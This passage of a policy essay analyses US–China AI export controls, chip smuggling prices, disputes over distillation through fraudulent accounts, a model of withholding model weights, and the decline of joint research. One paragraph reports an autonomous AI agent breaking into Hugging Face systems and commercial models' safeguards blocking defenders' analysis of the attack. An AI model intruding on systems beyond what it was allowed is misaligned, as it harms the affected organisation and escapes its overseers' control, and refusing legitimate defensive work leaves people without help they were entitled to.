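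The planning threshold is lower than it seems. An agent that completes each step correctly 90% of the time and cannot correct its mistakes will finish a 20-step task only about 12% of the time (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12). Rong expects the rules to affect the work agents of Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu if those companies transfer them abroad.

Another test covers agents that make rapid decisions in changing conditions. They would need a licence to be exported if they react within 200 milliseconds while controlling at least ten units, beat 90% of humans on standard game tests, and either plan 20 steps ahead or run ten agents together. Rong thinks this test is about military technology, but notes that systems built to play video games may also meet it. The draft would ban the export of high-performing agents made mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work, instead of requiring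 a licence.

The draft also covers some hardware knowledge, including designs for advanced AI chips and memory, and methods for running clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips. It does not cover products made with listed technologies, so Huawei could still sell its finished chips abroad but would need a licence to sell the designs.

### Using a model and possessing it

Companies can offer a model abroad in many ways, and only some of them would count as exports. Xie and Huang (2026), in *The Commerce Ministry Explains the Catalogue Revision*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, give the ministry's criterion, which is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Suppose Moonshot builds a new model with more than 2 trillion parameters, uses no core data and has not yet published the weights:

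| What Moonshot does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Lets foreigners use the model through a website, an app or their own software | Not covered |
| Puts a lightweight version on a customer's device | Not covered |
| Installs the model on Moonshot's own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Publishes the weights | Automatic licence |
| Installs the model on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |
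| Sells the technology to a foreign company | Ordinary licence |

China's draft controls are much narrower than the American order of June 2026, which appeared to treat any foreigner's use of Anthropic's models as an export. Under the draft, Chinese companies could keep earning money from foreign users without asking permission.

But hosted access can be cut off, as it was for Anthropic's customers in June. A German manufacturer that wants protection against a cutoff would do better with its own copy of the model, which the draft would make harder to get. It could avoid this problem by using open-weight models, as long as Chinese companies keep releasing them.

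### Whether open-weight releases would need permission

On the day of the announcement, Saillofest (2026), in *Pékin prépare un contrôle inédit sur l'exportation de ses modèles d'IA*, asked whether the controls would mean the end of large Chinese open-source models. The ministry's answers suggest that they would not. The controls would exempt technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. Companies that want to open-source AI technology would get automatic licences, which the ministry says would let them export almost as soon as they apply. Rong concludes that the open versions of Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro would face no real restriction. ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so the exemption for public technology would not cover it.

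That exemption, however, applies only after a model is released. Read literally, the draft would require Moonshot to get a licence to publish a new model above the threshold, even if officials always granted one. After publication, anyone could copy the weights without a licence. Automatic licences apply only to restricted technologies, so a company could not use one to publish a model trained on core data.

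The American rule on closed weights did not cover open-weight models. This difference from China's draft would matter little in practice while China's licences remained automatic, but officials could later decide to examine each application, and companies would already be used to applying. In the Straits Times column *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke argues that Beijing is not stopping the outflow now but is making clear that it can. It could stop the outflow only of models whose weights are not yet public.

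The first evidence of how officials treat such releases came within a week, when Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and another leading developer, MiniMax, had registered and then completed open-source releases and licensing for use abroad. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes the account as saying that companies "can continue with their commercialization efforts as usual". *China won't stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) calls this an approval, although the rule in force requires only registration. It also notes that people abroad were already using DeepSeek's models.

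If the report is right, officials expect companies to register open releases even before the list is final. The report is weak evidence for anything more. The state-affiliated account had reason to reassure foreign customers, and it named neither the models nor its source. Two quick registrations by famous companies also do not show what would happen if a developer wanted to publish a model that officials preferred to keep in China.

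### Why Beijing proposed the controls

The ministry says it wants to prevent misuse. Its spokesperson warned that criminals or other non-state groups could use some of the listed technologies to attack critical infrastructure. A few entries fit this explanation well. The draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and would require licences for technology that helps find software vulnerabilities.

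Most of the list is harder to explain as a precaution against misuse. One entry restricts the technology for building polysilicon production lines that can make at least 30,000 tonnes a year, which is of no use to a hacker. The top-ten test restricts a model for being better than its competitors, whether or not it is dangerous. The ministry also promises to remove technologies from the list once they are no longer advanced. And if misuse were the main concern, officials would have little reason to offer automatic licences for open-weight releases, since anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards.

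These features make more sense as industrial policy. Analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) say that China used to rely on importing technology but now exports it too, so it needs to stop core technologies from leaking out.

A recent case had shown officials how that could happen. Manus, a Chinese start-up, became famous for its AI agent in spring 2025 and moved its headquarters and main staff to Singapore that summer. In December the American company Meta agreed to buy it for more than $2 billion. Chinese ministries began investigating within two weeks and blocked the purchase in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that the deal was off. Rong thinks the case helped turn an improvised response into permanent rules. The registration duty now covers cases where a foreign company buys a technology's owner, as in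 the Manus deal. Yang (2026) had already reported in July, in *China weighs stricter AI and chip export curbs*, that Beijing was considering export controls on AI together with limits on foreign purchases of start-ups.

The draft's timing does not fit a reply to Washington very well. According to Yuyuan Tantian, work on it began in the first half of 2026. The ministries published it only weeks after Xi Jinping visited the United States, where the two governments agreed to lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods and start talks on AI. Beijing did have grievances, and Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) appeared five days after the draft. But China had named the American measures it was answering in its replies of June and August 2026, and this time the ministry said that it was not targeting any country.

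American influence is easier to see in the design. The draft uses the same 10^26 threshold, and the ministry defended its plans by pointing out that other major economies have controls too. Yuyuan Tantian insists, however, that American rules sort countries into friends and rivals, while China's use objective, measurable standards to regulate the act of exporting a technology. This is mostly accurate, but the ministry also promised easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China proposed.

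The controls could still be useful in negotiations. Rong says they provide bargaining chips for international talks on governing AI, and the TikTok dispute showed how much leverage a single entry on the list can give China. A draft suits bargaining especially well because officials can soften it without repealing anything. But China has already conceded much of what it might trade by promising automatic licences for open releases and leaving hosted services out of the controls. The ministries may have published the draft just before talks on AI as a bargaining move, but that would not explain why they included solar factories.

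Industrial policy therefore explains more of the list than any other motive. In Richardson's terms, the draft looks mainly like a rise in *g*, the level of restriction that China would choose regardless of what the United States did. It could still provoke a response, and Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator cited by China Money Network, warned that Washington might soon retaliate with its own restrictions. The American remote-access rule came a month later, but officials had been working on it since at least August.

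## How scarcity raises the value of what is withheld

The claimed cycle depends on restrictions making a technology more valuable, so that its holder guards it more closely and the other side tries harder to get it. Prices for smuggled AI chips are the clearest evidence that this happens. They also suggest that a ban does little to raise value until someone enforces it.

### Why a cap on supply opens a price gap

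Suppose five Chinese companies each want one AI server, and expect to earn $3 million, $2 million, $1.2 million, $900,000 and $600,000 from it. If anyone can buy a server for $550,000, all five do. If only two servers reach China, the price has to rise to just above $1.2 million before three companies give up. Another server would be worth $1.2 million to the third company but still costs $550,000 elsewhere, so $650,000 is the most anyone would pay to get round the restriction for one more server. That money could go towards buying early, smuggling, renting abroad or copying what others have made with such servers.

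*Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, a Reuters story published by The Standard in April 2026, reports that a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips cost about 7 million yuan ($1 million) in China and $550,000 in the United States, up from about 4 million yuan and $500,000 in late 2025. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that by late November 2026 sellers in China were asking up to $3.4 million, five to six times the American price.

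| | US price | Price in China | Gap | Seizure rate at which a smuggler breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | $500,000 | $570,000 | $70,000 | 12% |
| April 2026 | $550,000 | $1 million | $450,000 | 45% |
| November 2026 | about $620,000 | up to $3.4 million | about $2.8 million | 82% |

The November row uses the midpoint of Ferreira's markup range. The last column is one minus the ratio of the US price to the Chinese price, and leaves out freight, bribes and the risk of prison. In late 2025, a smuggler who lost one server in eight made no profit. A year later, one who got the top price could lose four in five and still make a profit. By raising prices, enforcement that makes chips scarcer therefore also pays for more determined smuggling, although part of the increase compensates smugglers for the greater risk.

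The B300 server price gap between China and the United States was small in late 2025 because smugglers were bringing in enough servers, even though Washington had barred the chip from China since its launch that September. Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, which summarises a Financial Times investigation, adds that renting chips used to be cheaper in China than in the United States for the same reason. By mid-2026, renting in China cost as much or more. Reuters' sources attribute the scarcity to a crackdown on smuggling that followed an American prosecution in March.

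Enforcement was only one cause of the rise in Chinese prices. Chinese AI companies needed far more computing power as their models' share of the world's AI usage rose from 5% to 32% in a year, by Morgan Stanley's count. Beijing also restricted supply by telling customs officers to block Nvidia's H200, a chip that Washington had approved for sale. The Chinese price rose by 75% while the American price rose by only 10%, so global demand alone cannot explain the gap. But nobody has separated the effect of American enforcement from those of Chinese demand and Beijing's block.

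Mineral prices also rose after China restricted exports. According to Argus, a firm that tracks commodity prices, the price of dysprosium in Europe roughly tripled within weeks of China's April 2025 licence rule.

### Stockpiling, smuggling and renting abroad

Buyers have a reason to stockpile if they expect the price gap to widen. A Chinese company that bought a B300 server in late 2025 saved about 3 million yuan compared with one that waited until April. The best-documented case of stockpiling is Samsung's shipment of 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory to Chinese customers just before the controls of December 2024. HSToday's *The Semiconductor Sanction Paradox*, an opinion essay, mentions that companies also stockpiled chips ahead of earlier American restrictions, but gives no quantities. Stockpiling gives governments a reason to announce new rules with less notice. BIS announced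 its remote-access rule in November 2026 only three days before it took effect.

Smuggling is harder to measure. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, estimated that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That range is so wide that it is little help in judging whether the trade is growing.

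Court cases show how large a single operation might be. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send Nvidia servers to Chinese buyers. At $500,000 a server, that sum would buy 5,000 servers containing 40,000 chips. Earlier cases were smaller. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) mentions two Chinese nationals whom American authorities arrested in California in August 2025 over chips worth tens of millions of dollars. GamersNexus reporters also travelled through Asia and met middlemen who match buyers with suppliers, and visited repair shops that salvage parts from broken boards. They found that the trade, which breaks American law, is "just a market" in China.

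After the Supermicro charges, Taiwan and Malaysia opened their own investigations, and traders lost some of their usual routes but found others. According to TechSpot's *Nvidia chip smugglers are now buying in Europe* (2026), sellers had begun redirecting shipments through Europe in late 2025 and later increased them, with Hong Kong as the last stop before mainland China. More prosecutions could mean either more smuggling or better policing. The rising price is more informative because it suggests that fewer chips were getting through than buyers wanted.

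Renting became attractive as prices rose. In April 2026 a B300 server in China rented for as much as 190,000 yuan a month on a one-year contract. At that rate, a tenant would take about three years to pay the equivalent of the purchase price. Renting also appealed to Chinese technology companies because many feared American sanctions if Nvidia hardware appeared in their accounts. They could also rent in other countries or obtain chips through subsidiaries there. The Business Standard's *Did China Exploit a Major US AI Chip Loophole?* describes American guidance aimed at future purchases by such subsidiaries, and the remaining worry that front companies would replace them.

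*Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in early November 2026 Nvidia told cloud companies abroad to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. The American remote-access rule followed within two weeks. *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that sellers were soon offering thousands of B300s they had intended for data centres serving Chinese customers, and that rental prices outside China dipped. The rule left more chips for everyone except Chinese customers, so it can widen the price gap by lowering prices elsewhere as well as raising them in China.

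The rule did not cause most of the year's price rise, though. A week before BIS announced it, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) had already reported a black-market price of $2.8 million for a B300 rack. Some buyers may have been anticipating the rule, which the press had predicted since August.

American officials have cited these workarounds to justify stricter controls. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said the November rules were meant to "close off indirect access", whether through smuggling or remote use. The higher prices caused by scarcity therefore help fund the evasion that leads to further restrictions.

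### The dispute over distillation

Scarce chips also make distillation more attractive, because training a model on a stronger model's answers can save a developer some research and computing. But OpenAI and Anthropic do not sell access to companies in China, so a Chinese developer that wants their models' answers in bulk has to hide who it is, which makes the distillation look more like theft.

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek using its models' outputs in this way. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Both companies have a commercial interest in attributing their rivals' progress to copying, and their claims rest on their own account records. The number of exchanges does not show how much the Chinese models improved as a result.

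The US government took up the complaint. By July its officials were threatening sanctions, and China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026) reported China's demand that the US stop politicising technology and trade. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued an advisory accusing six Chinese firms of industrial-scale distillation. China's foreign ministry dismissed the advisory as smears (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). By late October China was protesting against US sanctions on Chinese AI companies.

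Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports a fuller answer from China's commerce ministry. The ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use. It said some American companies had themselves disclosed distilling a large number of Chinese models. It accused Washington of trying to keep a monopoly on computing power and data, and promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acted against Chinese companies on this pretext. It also offered to discuss the matter in the two governments' planned talks on AI.

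The ministry's comparison with American companies is only partly fair. DeepSeek released its R1 model under a licence that permits almost any use, whereas the American companies complain about people who used false accounts to reach closed models. The ministry has a better point about the law, because breaking a company's terms of service is not the same as breaking an export control, and American rules have generally not treated the use of a hosted model as an export. A government that wants to punish distillation may therefore need a new restriction, and China has already promised to respond to any such restriction.

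### Whom withholding delays

An owner who withholds a model hopes to delay dangerous users, but may delay others more. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, analysed this problem mathematically. In the scenario, a laboratory must decide whether to release the weights of a model with both civilian and military uses. Sophisticated adversaries, such as foreign states or organised criminal groups, may be able to steal the weights, distil the model or find a foreign alternative. Opportunistic attackers use whatever is easy to get. Defenders, the many people and organisations that protect software, often lack the money or legal means to obtain a substitute.

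The laboratory can keep the model under controlled access or publish the weights, with or without default safeguards. It can also give selected defenders a head start before publishing.

Commey assumes that each group has a constant chance per year, λ, of finding a good enough substitute, which makes the average wait 1/λ years. Later harm counts for less than immediate harm, at a discount rate, ρ, of 0.35 a year. From these assumptions it follows that withholding prevents only part of the harm adversaries could do with immediate access:

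share of harm prevented = ρ / (ρ + λ)

| Adversaries' average wait for a substitute | Share of harm prevented |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 78% |
| 1.9 years | 40% |
| 1.05 years | 27% |
| 3 months | 8% |

Suppose the other effects of release, mainly better defence and more damage from opportunistic attackers, add up to a net benefit worth 40% of that harm. Withholding is the better choice only if adversaries would otherwise need more than about 1.9 years on average to catch up. Commey proves that there is at most one such threshold. There may be none, because opportunistic misuse can be severe enough to justify withholding however quickly a foreign state catches up.

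The argument for withholding weakens if defenders wait longer than adversaries for a substitute. In Commey's illustrative baseline, the average wait is 1.43 years for defenders and 1.05 years for adversaries. Withholding then prevents 27% of the adversaries' harm but gives up 33% of the protection defenders could have provided. After a year, adversaries have a 61% chance of having a substitute and defenders have a 50% chance, so release would add more to what defenders can do than to what adversaries can do. In the extreme case, a foreign state already has an equally capable model, and withholding hinders defenders without reducing that state's abilities.

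Even so, Commey does not conclude that laboratories should publish. Opportunistic attackers might have no other way to get the model and would gain its full abilities at once, and nobody can recall published weights. The best policy in the baseline is a head start for defenders followed by release with safeguards. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, release with safeguards was best in 44%, a head start in 31%, controlled access in 18% and release with minimal restrictions in 7%. These shares are not probabilities. With a wider range of assumptions, controlled access was best in 32% of cases.

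A head start helps only if defenders finish their work before adversaries find a substitute. At the baseline speeds, the chance that they do so within one year is about 70%. If defenders need two years on average and adversaries need three months, the chance falls to 11%, and even an unlimited head start would barely raise it. Whether Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos helps therefore depends on how quickly its partners repair software, as well as on who they are.

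Commey also describes an incident in which restrictions hindered defenders. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into some of the systems of Hugging Face, the model-hosting site. When Hugging Face staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack material. The staff completed the analysis with GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model running on their own machines. OpenAI's investigation later identified one of its own internal research models as the main cause of the intrusion. The case shows that safeguards can obstruct legitimate work, but it doesn't establish how often this happens.

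Commey's equations support part of the claimed cycle. As access becomes more valuable, each group puts more effort into finding a substitute and finds one sooner, so scarcity can shorten the delay it was supposed to create. But Commey compares the four policies with the speeds fixed and without letting the laboratory tighten its protection in response to losses, so the model cannot show whether the cycle repeats.

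A company may keep restricting access to its technology after the restrictions have stopped delaying anyone dangerous. Controlled access brings it subscriptions, usage data and dependent customers even if every adversary already has a substitute. If the company keeps those gains but does not bear the losses from the defensive work its restrictions prevent, it may withhold more than is good for society.

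### When a withheld technology loses value

A lead is worth only what it earns while it lasts, so withholding does not always raise value. Commey cites tests by Britain's AI Security Institute showing that in 2025 the best open-weight models matched closed models released six to ten months earlier. By July 2026 the lag was four to seven months. If a lead earns its owner $10 million a month, shortening it from 8 months to 5.5, the midpoints of those ranges, lowers its value from $80 million to $55 million. Scarcity would have to raise monthly earnings by about 45% to make up for the lost time. The institute's figures cover only cybersecurity. Chip controls might yet slow the next Chinese models, but they cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing a model it has already trained.

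Better methods can also make an expensive capability cheap. The institute estimated that processing 100 million tokens in a simulated cyberattack would cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures are based on list prices and do not measure how often the attacks succeeded. Still, if withholding a model gives its owner an advantage mainly because the model is costly to build or run, the owner can lose that advantage without anyone stealing anything.

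Chips have held their value much better, because a buyer cannot copy them. Nvidia launched the A100 in 2020 and has since replaced it with far faster chips. Yet Tom's Hardware reports that the price of an A100 server in China rose from about 200,000 yuan in late 2025 to as much as 600,000 by mid-2026.

Even scarce chips could lose value if customers settled on an alternative. Semafor's *Supply crunch drives Nvidia prices in China* reported that some of China's largest technology companies were scrambling to buy Huawei's chips in April 2026, while the price of Nvidia's B300 was doubling. Many buyers still paid the higher price for Nvidia's chips because Huawei could not yet make enough of its own and its programming software was much weaker than Nvidia's.

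The Chinese government judged the trade-off differently from those buyers. Months after Washington approved H200 sales, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that Nvidia had not sold one to a Chinese company. *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch* (Fadilpasic, 2026) reported the first small shipments of Nvidia chips only in September, under tight controls. Chinese companies were paying smugglers twice the American price for Nvidia servers while their government turned legal chips away at the border. A high black-market price therefore does not mean that Washington can get much from Beijing by offering to sell chips.

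## Closed datasets and cancelled research partnerships

A Chinese company that cannot legally buy Nvidia's chips can often still get them at a higher price, but it cannot buy a replacement for a research partnership. According to The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025), American and Chinese researchers wrote more than 46,000 AI papers together in a decade, more than researchers from any other pair of countries. Both governments have limited the data, money and travel that such work depends on.

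### What joint research provides that trade does not

Much of what scientists know never appears in their papers. People who have trained a large model remember which runs failed and which odd results turned out to be harmless, and their colleagues learn this by working alongside them. Research partners also share people and equipment. For *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (2024), Jia, Roberts and colleagues interviewed 12 scientists. Several relied on laboratories and machines in China, and many had recruited graduate students through their Chinese partners.

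Some research requires studying another country's population. In the 1990s, American and Chinese health officials worked together on a study that neither side could easily have done alone. They studied almost 250,000 women in China and found that folic acid pills taken around conception prevent serious defects of the brain and spine.

Each side also learns something about the other's intentions through long collaborations. A researcher who has worked with a foreign laboratory for years knows what its members are trying to build and what worries them. This knowledge would give the government in the earlier trust example more evidence than the single restriction it had to judge its rival by.

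Research partners may also hear about problems early. In July 2019, an American epidemiologist who worked inside China's disease control agency left Beijing after learning that the US government would end her post. The coronavirus outbreak began a few months later. She might not have heard of it sooner, but the United States had lost one of the few people who could have. Similarly, an AI laboratory that saw a model behave dangerously might tell a coauthor long before publishing anything.

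### Rules on sending data abroad

Since 8 April 2025, the Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) has limited transactions that give China and five other countries access to large amounts of data about Americans. JD Supra's *New DOJ rule limits cross-border data transfers to protect national security* explains that the rule bans data brokerage and any access to bulk data on human genes and proteins. It allows some other transactions under security conditions. The genomes of more than 100 people count as bulk data, even with the names removed. Occidental College's *DOJ Sensitive Data Rule* tells staff that the rule "functions like an export control".

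Officials feared that foreign governments would use such data for blackmail and espionage and, as SecurityWeek reports, to improve AI that threatens national security. The fear is reasonable because someone whose genetic data is stolen cannot change their genome the way they could change a password.

The Justice Department's rule exempts work under federal grants, which would have left much medical research untouched. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of that research, closed this gap with its *Implementation Update* (2025), which barred institutions in the same six countries from its controlled databases from 4 April. The University of Marburg's *Researchers from China and five other 'countries of concern' barred* (2025) reports that the ban covers 21 databases, on subjects including genetic variation, cancer and brain disease, and stopped joint projects that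 used them. In October 2025 NIH also ended most sharing of Americans' blood and tissue samples with these countries, according to UCSF's *NIH Policy on Enhancing Security Measures for Human Biospecimens (NOT-OD-25-160)*.

China had restricted such data much earlier. It has regulated exports of human genetic material since 1998, and a 2019 regulation stopped foreign organisations from collecting it in China on their own. Rules from 2023 require a security review before anyone sends the genome sequences of more than 500 people abroad. Two 2021 laws extended controls to personal information generally and to "important data", the category that also appears in China's draft AI controls. Regulators relaxed these rules in March 2024, partly by exempting academic data that contain neither personal information nor important data. A year earlier, CNKI, China's largest academic database, had cut off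 many foreign universities' access to its dissertations and statistical yearbooks.

Both governments came to regard data about their populations as a strategic asset, and their data rules seem to be a result of that more than a reply to each other's rules. China's genetic rules are older than the trade war, and the American rule comes from fear of what China could do with the data. But the two sets of rules compound each other. A study that compares American and Chinese patients may need permission from both countries, and if each independently allowed 70% of such studies, only 49% would go ahead.

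### The research-security case and the China Initiative

Joint research is both valuable and hard to protect because people carry the knowledge in their heads. Export controls exempt fundamental research, so a university laboratory can often teach a visitor skills that help a foreign factory replace machines it cannot buy. Officials who worry about loopholes in the chip controls have good reason to worry about this exemption too.

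China has also tried to acquire foreign knowledge without its partners' consent. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon et al., 2024) describes many American measures as responses to forced technology transfer and corporate espionage. China's Thousand Talents programme recruited scientists from abroad, and some hid their participation. Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist with American military and NIH grants, was offered up to $50,000 a month under his contract, and in 2021 a jury convicted him of lying to investigators about it. When a scientist hides a second employer, funders cannot judge where the results of the research they paid for are going.

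*Changes in co-publication patterns* (2022) cites a Justice Department statement that around 60% of all trade secret theft cases had some link to China. *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, published by the Australian defence research institute ASPI, cites the institute's 2018 finding that Australian universities were working with Chinese military scientists, often through universities that seemed civilian.

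The US Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to prosecute economic espionage. Flynn and colleagues count 77 cases before it ended in 2022, but only a small share included a charge of economic espionage, according to *Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025). Many of the cases involved researchers who had failed to disclose Chinese posts or income. NIH had meanwhile begun asking universities to investigate undisclosed foreign funding. By July 2021, disclosed cases involved 214 scientists at 93 institutions, and 90% of them had a connection to China. Some scientists lost their grants or jobs.

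In *The China Initiative must end*, Thorp (2022) argued that prosecutors had found hardly any evidence of trade secrets reaching China early. Thorp edits the *Science* journals, whose readers had suffered from the programme. The lack of proven thefts is also weak evidence that few occurred, since careful spies leave little trace. But it does suggest that prosecuting people over grant forms was a poor way to find spies.

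The programme also frightened far more people than it investigated. Jia and colleagues identified 35,140 senior life scientists in the United States who had published with a partner in China, about 164 for every scientist in the disclosed NIH cases. The security case is strongest for requiring disclosure and refusing partners with military ties, which address the known abuses, and weaker for discouraging joint work in general. In January 2026 a jury convicted the former Google engineer Linwei Ding of stealing AI secrets for China's benefit, but he took the files from his employer, so ending university partnerships would not have protected them.

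### Narrower agreements, visas and a conference boycott

The US and China have cooperated on science under an agreement signed in 1979. They let it lapse in August 2024 and renewed it that December for five years. The renewed agreement covers only basic research and excludes critical and emerging technologies such as AI. ASPI says it also dropped provisions that encouraged ties between institutions outside government channels. Universities can still work together without the agreement, but they have less official support if anyone questions the work.

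US Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill in January 2025 that would have gone much further. The Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act (S.321) would have barred Americans from doing AI research in China or with Chinese institutions, and from trading AI technology with China. The Senate sent it to a committee. The Internet Governance Project describes the bill as a response to the release of DeepSeek's model. If so, Hawley was reacting to a Chinese technical success, which DeepSeek had published for anyone to use, rather than to a Chinese restriction.

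Both sides restrict travel. In 2018 the State Department shortened visas for some Chinese graduate students in sensitive fields. Two years later, President Trump barred graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's policy of merging civilian and military technology. In February 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly because they might reveal secrets there. Beijing also reportedly stopped Manus's founders from leaving China while Meta was trying to buy the company, according to ThreatCluster's *China's AI Talent Exodus Sparks Boycott of US Conference Amid Sanctions Dispute* (2026).

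China has also made foreign partnerships less central to its policy. Since 2020 it has stopped rewarding academics for publishing in international journals. Its five-year plan for 2016–20 had a separate programme for international science cooperation, but the next two plans did not. The Quincy Institute, a Washington research group, cautions that this does not mean cooperation has become unimportant to Beijing.

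The clearest case of a research restriction provoking a response began with a mistake. On 23 March 2026, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, published a handbook that linked to a broad US government database of sanctioned organisations. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) explains that this implied a ban on papers from dozens of Chinese institutions and their co-authors. Huawei, a former sponsor, was among those institutions. Chinese professional bodies called for a boycott, and NeurIPS reversed the policy after four days. It apologised and blamed a misunderstanding with its lawyers, since American law required a much narrower exclusion (NeurIPS, 2026).

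In its *Statement* (2026) of 27 March, the China Association for Science and Technology said it would no longer pay for scholars to attend NeurIPS 2026 and would instead spend the money on Chinese conferences, or on international ones that respected Chinese scholars. It also stopped counting NeurIPS 2026 papers as major achievements in applications for its projects. According to The Wire China, the association kept this position after the apology and began asking organisers of Chinese AI conferences how they could become more competitive.

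In this case, every step of the claimed cycle up to substitution happened within three weeks, and China's response outlasted the restriction that provoked it. China could respond this way because it had presented more papers than the United States at the previous year's conference. But the association is only one funder, and some Chinese researchers were still undecided about submitting papers, including one whose coauthors in several countries wanted different things.

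### What happened to scientists with foreign partners

The best evidence on the effects of these policies comes from comparing similar scientists. Suppose citations fall by 20% among researchers with Chinese partners and by 10% among those with partners elsewhere. The second group shows roughly what would have happened anyway, so tensions with China account for the other ten points. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if citations in both groups would otherwise have changed by the same percentage.

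Jia and colleagues compared their 35,140 scientists with 78,086 others whose foreign partners were all outside China. After 2018, the first group's output of biomedical papers fell by about 2% relative to the second, and citations to those papers fell by about 10%. Jia and colleagues could not tell whether the work had become worse or other scientists had become less willing to cite it. Scientists at universities with publicly known investigations did no worse than those elsewhere, which suggests that the declines came from widespread caution rather than from particular investigations.

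Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied science and engineering as a whole in *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*. They matched 6,926 American scientists who had often published with Chinese partners to 13,685 who had similar careers and funding but other foreign partners. From 2019, the first group received 17.5% less federal research money a year and moved further from its earlier topics. By the end of 2021, 8% of the first group had stopped publishing, compared with 5% of the second.

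Scientists recovered some of the lost funding by changing topics, but those of Asian descent or in the most sensitive fields did not. Some of the funding may have been lost because scientists stopped applying. *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022) found that the China Initiative discouraged experienced Chinese-American scientists from seeking federal grants, especially in engineering and computer science.

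Aghion and colleagues found losses among researchers in China too, comparing those whose foreign coauthors had been American with those whose foreign coauthors had been European. Citations fell by 6% in the first group relative to the second, and papers in top journals fell by about 9%. Losing one American coauthor from a four-author paper led to an estimated loss of about one whole paper, rather than the quarter of a paper that might be expected, as if each American coauthor had been essential to the whole paper.

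By contrast, Flynn and colleagues found that output hardly changed among researchers in China who had relied on reading and citing American science. Together, the two studies suggest that Chinese scientists can replace American papers more easily than American partners, as one would expect if partners pass on knowledge that papers leave out.

Flynn and colleagues also used hundreds of thousands of online CVs to follow students. After 2016, ethnically Chinese students became 15% less likely to enter American doctoral programmes, and those who came became 4% less likely to stay after graduating. Many of the students the United States lost went to other English-speaking countries rather than back to China. Among ethnically Chinese researchers already in the United States, productivity fell by 8 to 11%.

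Many of these changes began around 2016, before the visa limits and the China Initiative, and they also affected ethnically Chinese scientists from third countries. Applications and enrolments fell more at universities in Republican-leaning states. Flynn and colleagues conclude that perceived hostility mattered more than formal rules. Repealing a rule may therefore not restore the partnerships. Four years after the China Initiative ended, Ren Mengye of New York University told The Wire China that American researchers still worried about giving talks at Chinese universities.

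### Separating policy from the pandemic and China's growth

None of those four studies is specifically about AI. Researchers studying AI collaboration have mostly counted joint papers, and the counts can appear to contradict each other. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.4 million AI publications and, as The Wire China reports, found that American–Chinese partnerships peaked in 2019. But *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026), which uses data up to 2021, found that American papers were becoming more likely to have a Chinese coauthor, while Chinese papers had become slightly less likely to have an American one since 2017.

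Both trends can occur together because China's output has grown so fast. According to *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025), China's share of the world's AI publications rose from 4.9% in 2000 to 35.9% in 2025, while the American share fell from 27.6% to 12.0%. An invented example shows what such growth does to the figures:

| | Before | After |
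|---|---|---|
| Chinese papers | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| American papers | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Joint papers | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Joint papers as a share of Chinese papers | 10% | 5% |
| Joint papers as a share of American papers | 10% | 15% |
| Collaboration intensity | 10% | 8.7% |

Joint work has grown by half, yet it has lost half its share of Chinese research. The last row follows ASPI's measure, which divides joint work by the geometric average of the two countries' output:

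intensity = joint papers / √(Chinese papers × American papers)

ASPI applied a version of this to more than 7 million papers on 74 technologies. Intensity had fallen almost to its 2005 level by 2024. Growth alone can lower intensity, as in the example, but ASPI found that the volume of joint work had also fallen since 2019.

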